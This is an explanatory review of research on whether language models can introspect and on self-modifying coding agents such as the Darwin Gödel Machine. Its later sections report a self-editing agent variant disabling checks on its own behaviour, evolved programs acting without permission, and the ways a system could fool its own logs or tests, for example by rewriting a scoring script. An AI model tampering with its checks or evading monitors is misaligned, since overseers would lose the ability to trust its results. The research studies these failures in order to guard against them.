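These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Lindsey got his best results from the two most capable models he tested, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not reliably perform better.

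### The mechanism and the role of training

Macar and colleagues traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts through two groups of features, which are simple patterns that a separately trained tool picks out of a layer's computation. The gates are active by default and promote the answer "no". The evidence carriers are in earlier layers and respond to injections. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they all tend to switch off the same gates, and the model can then say "yes".

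To test this account, they set the gates back to the values they would have had without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gate values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming the concept, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of naming from detection.

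The ability to tell injected trials from the others appears late in training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant, produced output that reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. It still could not tell the trials apart after being trained to imitate good answers, but it could after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Training on the same pairs with the preferences reversed did not produce the ability. It is still unclear why training on ordinary preferences between answers does.

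Later training also makes models deny things they can detect. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that makes chat models refuse requests. Removing it from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, added to the model's activations at all times, that improved detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. They think it mainly makes the model more assertive without changing the underlying mechanism. If so, a developer can greatly change how often a model reports an injection without changing how well it can detect one.

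Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. In each of their three models, they found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which label it gives. They then combined two runs with injections at different words, taking the gate heads' output from one run and the router heads' output from the other. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

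They also injected a concept at one word and redirected the router heads' attention to another word. Averaged over the kinds of labels, the models' most common answer was the word the heads now attended to, although nothing had been injected there. A model's report can therefore be wrong even when the model contains the right information, if something interferes with the few heads that pass it on.

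Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much for detection in Gemma 3 27B. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. To identify where an injection occurred, a model must move information from that place to the end of the prompt, which is what attention heads do.

### Injections and other anomalies

In most of these experiments, an injection is the only unusual event, so a model that responds to anything unusual would do just as well as one that recognises an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the text of the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, despite instructions to distinguish the two.

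Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general, which falls short of monitoring their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. They disagree mainly about how strictly to define "introspection". Under either definition, Singh and colleagues' result matters to anyone checking whether a model has been tampered with, because an odd prompt can trigger the same report as tampering.

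### Which states a model can put into words

Injected patterns are artificial, so a model that can report them may not be able to report states that arise in normal use. In July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues instead looked for the internal representations that a model can express.

The Jacobian lens measures how an activation affects what a model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If an activation pattern reliably makes later mentions of France more likely, for example, the lens labels it "France", even if the model is not about to say the word.

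Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens finds. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the J-space as lying within a band of intermediate layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small part of processing becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest remains automatic. The model can use a representation of France in the J-space to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Many of its other abilities, such as writing grammatically, do not depend on the J-space.

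If this picture is right, even an honest and accurate self-report would cover only a small part of what a model computes. A model can also have a concept in the J-space without introspecting in Lindsey's sense. A model that is ready to say "love" might not represent the fact that it is thinking about love, and Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes such cases.

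## Experiments that compare a model's self-reports with an outsider's account

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it a question about itself, asking another system the same question about that model, and checking both answers against the facts. This doesn't require inserting anything into the model's activations. If the model does better although both had the same public evidence, it has privileged access to the answer. People usually have privileged access to their own headaches but not to their own height, which anyone can measure.

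The result of such a test depends on who the outsider is and what they may do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version, in which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a more reliable method than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. The model can make mistakes and still pass. It passes if it can easily report something that an outsider could find only through a long analysis of its activations, but fails if the outsider could learn as much from its output with no more computation.

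### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. If the model would respond with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They also asked whether the model would answer with an even number, and whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

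Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They then trained other models as outsiders, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

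The trained models' predictions also reflected information that their training examples did not contain. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, but the examples gave only the most likely answer. On one such task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training an outsider reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

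In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to describe the new behaviour. It was therefore not just reciting facts it had learned about its earlier self.

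The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the requested property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. Even after training, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

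Models also had no self-prediction advantage when predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. This failure matters more than the others because users would like a model to warn them that it gives in to pressure.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone can find out what a model would answer by giving it the prompt. Doing so takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and is more reliable, so the models did not introspect under a literal reading of the strict definition. Song and colleagues still cite the study as evidence of privileged access. They seem to have in mind an outsider who isn't allowed to run the model.

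### Grammar judgements and near-identical models

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its statements could fit its own behaviour best even if it had no access to its internal states. Similarly, someone who assumes that everyone shares her taste in food will be most accurate about herself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore used near-copies of a model as outsiders in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

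They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that were otherwise nearly the same. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

- **Directly.** They calculated log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P(S) is the probability the model assigns to sentence S.
- **By asking.** They asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

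If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

All the models picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance, whether measured by their answers or their probabilities. But on the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. A model's answers matched the probabilities of a near-copy about as well as its own. After the researchers controlled for how similar the models were, each model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. They found the same when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences and random words, where there was no correct answer to make all the models agree.

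A sentence's probability may be a poor measure of what a model knows about grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises grammatical sentences from a model's activations. The classifier's scores correlate only weakly with the sentences' probabilities. A model could use this internal information to answer grammar questions, and the test would not count that as introspection. This concern applies less to the word-prediction experiment, because probability is a natural measure of which word a model expects next.

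The grammar study is consistent with Binder and colleagues' results, since its models had no training in self-prediction and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly without that training. But Binder and colleagues never used a near-copy of the model as the outsider, so similarity could account for some of the advantage they found. Song and colleagues accept that other models, such as larger commercial ones, might introspect about language.

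### The temperature case

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a separate step then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At zero, the step always picks the highest-scoring token, and at high temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. The model's input does not include the temperature setting.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Some reports fail even this "lightweight" test. After writing a poem about elephants, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating what human writers say.

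Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the model's own temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low" because the sentence was plain and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the report through the sentence. They offer it as an illustration and say that the model is not always right.

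Song and colleagues reply with an analogy in which someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, and his body caused the reading, but he knows this only from an instrument that anyone in the room could read.

They also tested four newer models from OpenAI and Google at 21 temperatures, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing.

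The outsiders failed too, so the sentences probably contained little information about the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature, but it was no longer available to Song and colleagues. In principle, though, a model has evidence that a reader of the sentence lacks. It computed the scores, so it could detect that many of the chosen tokens had low scores. The four models apparently didn't use this evidence.

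### Models trained to explain their own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe activations directly. The model they wanted to explain was Llama 3.1 8B, and they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a feature, a simple pattern in Llama's activations, and use existing tools to describe the text that triggers it. A feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris gets the description "city names".
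2. Insert the feature into another model's input as if it were a word, and train that model, the explainer, to output the description.
3. Test the explainer on features that were not in its training.

They also tested whether the explainers could describe Llama's whole activations, which were not part of the training. One explainer was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows two scores, each out of 100. The first rates how well a description matches the reference, and the second measures how well it predicts when the activation pattern appears.

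| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (the previous release) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation prepared in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own internals better than Qwen3 8B or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B explained them. But its close relatives did equally well at explaining its features, and the previous release also matched it on whole activations. Any privileged access is therefore shared among closely related models, as the similarity argument from the grammar study would predict.

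The copy of Llama 3.1 8B also had an advantage in two other tasks. One was to predict how an output would change if some of the activations came from a different prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. The other was to predict how an answer would change if certain words were removed from the prompt. Training changes the explainer but not the model it explains, so the copy learns to explain the model as it was before this training.

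In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained similar systems, called Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations. Singh and colleagues include this work among the studies that conclude that models explain their own internals better than other models can.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

Singh and colleagues regard a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report. By their account, Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose flats, refrigerators, holidays and so on for 100 imaginary people. Each option had five numerical attributes. For each person, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to generate example choices, which they showed to the models without revealing the weights.

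In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The answers correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The weights were random, so the models could not infer them from common sense about what people want from a flat, and their guesses before training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choices not covered in that training. It also made the models better at reporting preferences the researchers had not given them.

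Training may have stored a fact about each set of weights, and the model may have recalled that fact later without observing any decision. The model's access to the weights is also privileged only compared with that of an outsider who sees a single conversation. An outsider who sees many choices can estimate the weights statistically, as the researchers did to check the reports.

### Controlling an internal score

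In neurofeedback, a person watches a live readout of their own brain activity and learns to change that activity. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this method and reported that language models can control their activations. They gave a model example sentences with labels based on its own activations, for instance along a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

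Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the model can succeed by writing about kindness, since this produces the activations usually found with such sentences. Anyone who reads the examples can guess the target. In another version of the task, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence, but the model could still have been planning a kind one. Lindsey's prompt also gave away the target, because it told the models to think about aquariums.

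Aoki and colleagues therefore made models repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, and it was supposed to maximise this score without knowing how the researchers calculated it. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as positive sentiment in the model's activations. The score rose with positivity in one condition, fell with it in another, and was random in a third. Because the text was fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

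Aoki and colleagues tested four open models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five layers, using both the probe and the model's own judgement of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons between the first two conditions, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. They conclude that these models can't reliably control such states. They add that the failure doesn't rule out the ability, and that success by a future model would be an early warning that it might learn to hide its intentions from people who monitor its activations.

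Still, 45 significant results are far more than chance would produce. Control is one possible explanation, but the 24 sentiment results have a simpler one. If the probe rates a sentence as slightly positive, the model gets high scores in one condition and low scores in the other. A series of high scores resembles praise, which alone might make the model's activations more positive.

### The case against introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

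In May 2026 Singh and colleagues argued that none of this work establishes introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess".

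They first reexamined a task in which Ji-An and colleagues' models predicted labels based on their own activations. This seems to require access to those activations, but two checks suggested otherwise:

- They shuffled the moral labels at random before using them to find a direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer corresponded to morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.
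- For labels based on the main directions in which the activations vary, they trained a simple classifier on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. It did at least as well as the models.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model then has to predict how strongly its activations favour each belief, using three categories. For the strength of the original belief, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are.

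These checks show that the two tasks don't require privileged access, though Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models might still have it. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test, because a model may be able to report the directions it uses but not an arbitrary one.

Concept injection meets the first condition, so the argument there depends on the second. A model that classifies film reviews also uses its activations, but this isn't usually called introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to a reflective program obtaining descriptions of the values in its memory. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule might be very accurate without representing anything about the model's processing, so accuracy alone cannot establish the second condition.

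Better evidence would be an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. This state should also distinguish an intervention from its usual effects, such as large activations.

Singh and colleagues think the main positive results can be explained without second-order computation. Binder and colleagues' models could have simulated an answer and read off a letter, and Plunkett's could have recalled a stored fact. Singh and colleagues say the advantage of models trained to explain themselves follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, which any other model must first learn to translate.

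### Replies, and what the disagreements are about

Li and colleagues' results largely support the claim about architecture. Preparing a translation in advance closed more than four fifths of the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller model on features, and more than half of it on whole activations. But an advantage that comes from a shared format still counts as privileged access, which Li and colleagues define as greater accuracy. Under the strict definition, the shared format even strengthens the case for privileged access, since an outsider has to use computation on the translation.

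The second condition is harder to defend, because Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for it. They also note that philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Someone who only wants accurate reports could accept the rule about large activations, as long as nobody alters the activations without making them larger.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence for privileged access from ordinary explanations. A model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models that had given the same answer. This was also true of Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. However, all the outside models came from other families, so similarity may again explain the advantage.

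Other tests may share the flaw that Singh and colleagues found. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, cites work showing that a system without access to a model's activations can pass standard tests of describing them.

Experiments could help settle some of these disputes. To measure how much of Binder and colleagues' result is due to similarity, researchers could train a near-copy of the model to predict the model's behavior. If the near-copy did as well as the model itself, the result would not be evidence of privileged access. Researchers could also test whether Plunkett's models recall stored facts or observe their decisions by altering the activations that drive a choice and checking whether the weights the models report change too.

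The temperature dispute is mostly about how to define introspection. Both sides agree that the model reads its own text, but they disagree about whether that counts as introspection. The dispute between Singh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues about injected concepts is also mostly about the definition. The strict definition is more useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a self-report, because a report that an outsider could produce just as easily adds nothing to the outsider's own check.

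## Trials of agents that rewrite their own code

A programmer cannot prove that a new search tool will help a coding agent, because the benefit depends on how the agent's language model uses the tool, and no one has axioms that describe this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a test. The agent first makes the change, and a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks) then measures the result.

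### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that passes tasks to a language model and carries out the model's instructions. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real Python projects. An archive stores every working version of the agent, and each of 80 rounds adds at most one:

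1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose.** It draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random, or sometimes assigns a general goal that the designers wrote. For a failed task, OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of the attempt, including the results of tests that the agent never saw, and proposes a general improvement.
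3. **Edit.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 60 if it passes the first stage. The strongest agents attempt 200.
5. **Keep.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for the first step. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

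σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score, c is the number of its children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children is about as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of starting a successful line.

The agent can rewrite its scaffold, meaning its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. It cannot change the weights of its language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run. It also cannot change the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, because these are outside its code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave letting an agent retrain its own model to future work.

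### The scores

In 80 rounds, the best score on the SWE-bench subset rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had learned to view and replace individual lines, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed:

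| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because a bad edit then became the starting point for all later edits. In the full run, which kept the archive, the best agent had some ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

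One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the public logs contain only one run of the full system on that benchmark. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the improvement there was not due to one lucky run.

### Later systems

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, also from 2025, raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores, reached 56.7% on 60 tasks. Both results come from a summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026).

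In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the diagnosis step. Their system can compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before it proposes an edit. It scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, it raised the score of an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%.

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the systems used different models and subsets. For example, Liu and colleagues' Polyglot agent started at 50.8%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the older model o3-mini, finished at 38.0%. Liu and colleagues also prove that comparing attempts makes a successful repair more likely, but they assume that the comparison correctly narrows down where the fault lies.

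### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Language models' output is partly random, so an agent run twice on the same test will usually get two different scores. This makes the highest score in an archive misleading.

Suppose that an agent solves 20% of tasks on average, and that 80 edits leave its ability exactly as it was. Each of the 80 new agents takes the test once, and its score varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the figure that He uses for the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 80 is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean:

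20 + 2.43 × 2.3 ≈ 25.6%.

The best score has risen by more than 5 points, although no edit improved the agent. On a retest, the top-scoring version would average 20%.

Suppose instead that the edits make the agents' true abilities vary around 20%, also with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.25 points, and the best of 80 scores is about 27.9%. Half of the variance is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead over 20% is noise, and the winner would score about 24% on a second test.

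A second test on the same tasks removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't show whether an edit happens to suit those particular tasks. Checking that requires testing the winner on tasks that weren't used in the search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, where it scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This gain of 16.5 points was smaller than the 24-point gain on the search tasks, even though the full benchmark includes those tasks.

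Noise this small cannot explain a rise of 30 points, and other tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm that much of the improvement was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and with either of two Claude models, it beat the first agent on Polyglot by little more than a point.

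From the start, Darzi and colleagues used some tasks to choose agents and others only for the final score. Their agent was much simpler, a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. In each run they tried 96 edits on 16 tasks and picked the edit with the highest score. On new tasks, the edited agent beat the original by only 1.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Longer searches with the Huxley–Gödel rule gained 3.7 to 6.6 points. The best method, which predicts an edit's usefulness from its text, gained 4.3 to 7.8.

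A gain on new tasks shows that the model and its new scaffold together solve more problems of that kind. The model's weights are the same, so the gain does not show that the model itself has become more capable. Part of the gain may also come from using more computation per task, as when an agent makes several attempts and picks one. The gain also does not show that the agent has become better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that a gain would show this, because editing an agent is a programming task.

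### Does the diagnosis do the work, or the selection?

A rising score has two possible explanations. The system may find out why an agent failed and fix the cause, or it may produce many variants without much insight and keep the good ones. He (October 2026) used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test the first explanation, edit by edit.

The test relies on the system drawing the failed task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If it made no difference which failed task o1 read about, that task would have a 10% chance of being among the 4. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of repairs to expect if the diagnosis had no effect.

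He could include 145 edits from six runs. Of these, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4. The repair rate for the parents' other failures was 11.6%, and chance could easily explain the difference. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits repaired its own failure. If reading about a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by 8 percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting the effect.

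The edits may still have been useful despite this result. The prompt told o1 to propose general improvements, and the agent that carried them out never saw the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines. An edit like that may help equally with many tasks, in which case He's measure would show no effect. But if the diagnosis had found causes specific to some failures, those failures should have been repaired more often.

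In the main run, the average edit raised the score by only 1.1 points, and a typical edit repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. But the effects of edits varied widely, so selection could still favor the ones that helped. In a simulation of the run, edits had an average effect of zero but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, compared with 50% for the best real agent. Because the simulation takes its figures from the same run, it shows only that selection could have produced the rise without directed repairs. The real edits were also far from random changes to the text, since a model that knows how to program wrote them.

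He's results also suggest that agents that edit themselves did better than a fixed editor because better agents broke their code less often, not because they made more useful edits. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits. The gap between 50.0% and 39.0% could also be partly luck, because 90% of the simulated runs of the full system ended between 37% and 65%.

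Diagnosis can help when the editor is shown the failure itself. In further experiments by He, small models revised their own written instructions after being shown a question they had got wrong and its correct answer. Qwen3-4B corrected its answer to the question 20 percentage points more often than when it was shown a similar question it had failed. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance.

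Repairing one question often caused failures on others. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B repaired 14 of the 27 questions it was shown, but its overall score fell by an average of 19 points, mostly because it had rewritten a line about the length and format of answers. The revisions did raise the score when He had planted faulty rules that caused many failures at once.

Even then, the model could misread its own instructions. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". Seven of its 12 diagnoses of such failures mentioned the rule, but in six of those the model wrote that it had not followed the rule, although it had. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem.

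These experiments used small models, and the logs come from a single system with models from 2024. A stronger model may diagnose its failures better. But in the only self-editing system examined this way, there is no sign that reading about a failure helped to repair it.

### Failures that persist across generations

Selection by score can also preserve a fault. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, also from October, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check permissions before acting, for example before writing a file or spending a user's money. Language models edited these programs over many generations to make them cheaper to run. The editing models did not change, and every history began with a correct program, called the founder. A separate record of each program's actions showed whether it had done anything forbidden. A program that refused every request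 did not count as correct.

The founder checks permission for every request. A common way to save money is to store the answer and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the original tests. After a few generations, the researchers added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing the version number. The founder still worked, but programs that relied on stored answers could now act without permission, and 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised did.

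The researchers then tested archives of programs in 48 histories. Half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive, and the other half used OpenEvolve, a similar system. In 22 histories, the system was still selecting the same unsafe program when the history ended after 100 edits. Every one of these archives contained a correct program, but the unsafe one had a higher score from before the rule changed.

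Failures also persisted without any new rule. Many systems keep running the current program when all proposed replacements fail their tests, even if the current program has failed too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared several remedies:

- **Testing the archive again.** When the system updated all the old scores after the rule change, it selected a correct program in all 48 histories. On new combinations of events that the tests had not covered, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.
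- **Testing what runs.** Retesting only the program that the model edits next did not help, because the unsafe program continued to run. Retesting the program that runs did.
- **Falling back.** When every candidate failed, returning to the founder ended the unsafe actions at once. This works only while the founder is correct. In another trial, a new requirement made every earlier program invalid, and the safe choice was to pause until an edit passed.
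- **Editing the founder.** Starting from 42 programs that had already failed, three weaker models left 14 unsafe after six generations when they edited the failed program, and only 1 when they edited the founder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all of them either way.

In 288 histories without a rule change, the system could return to any earlier program that passed the current tests. All 288 ended with a correct program, and running costs fell by 43.5% on average, not counting testing. Without this safeguard, and with full testing only from the fourth generation, running costs fell by 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were correct.

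The tasks were artificial, and the researchers knew exactly which actions were allowed. The remedies also depend on correct tests that the edited program cannot modify. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to modify its tests. In a side experiment, one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled the checks on its own behaviour.

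## Systems that can change their own inspection tools

A test is evidence about a property of a system only if its result depends on that property. A fuel gauge is evidence about how much fuel is in a tank because the needle drops as the fuel runs out. If someone glues the needle to "full", the reading may still be correct, but nobody can learn the fuel level from it. A system that can change its own inspection tools, such as its logs, tests or evaluators, may be able to make their results stop depending on what they are meant to measure.

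### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that 90% of an agent's new versions are safe, and that a test passes 99% of the safe versions and 5% of the unsafe ones. Then

P(safe, given a pass) = (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%.

Let q be the probability that an unsafe version tampers with the test and therefore passes for certain. Unsafe versions then pass at a rate of q + 0.05(1 − q). If q is 0.5, a version that passes has a 94.4% probability of being safe. If q is 1, the probability is 89.9%, slightly below the 90% probability before testing. In that case, a failed test would show that the version is safe, because only safe versions would fail.

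A test that a system can tamper with can still be useful, depending on how often unsafe versions of the system tamper with it. The test can't measure this, because successful tampering looks just like a genuine pass. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of when an agent would tamper, a record of its edits, or a second check that it cannot reach.

### Three ways to break the dependence

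Suppose a script scores a program by counting how often the word "ERROR" appears in its log. The program could edit the script to count a different word. It could also leave the script alone and change what the script reads, by writing "NOTICE" in the log instead. Or a person could try a hundred random variants of the program and keep the one with the lowest count. If one variant has a bug that stops it from writing to the log, it wins, although nobody intended this.

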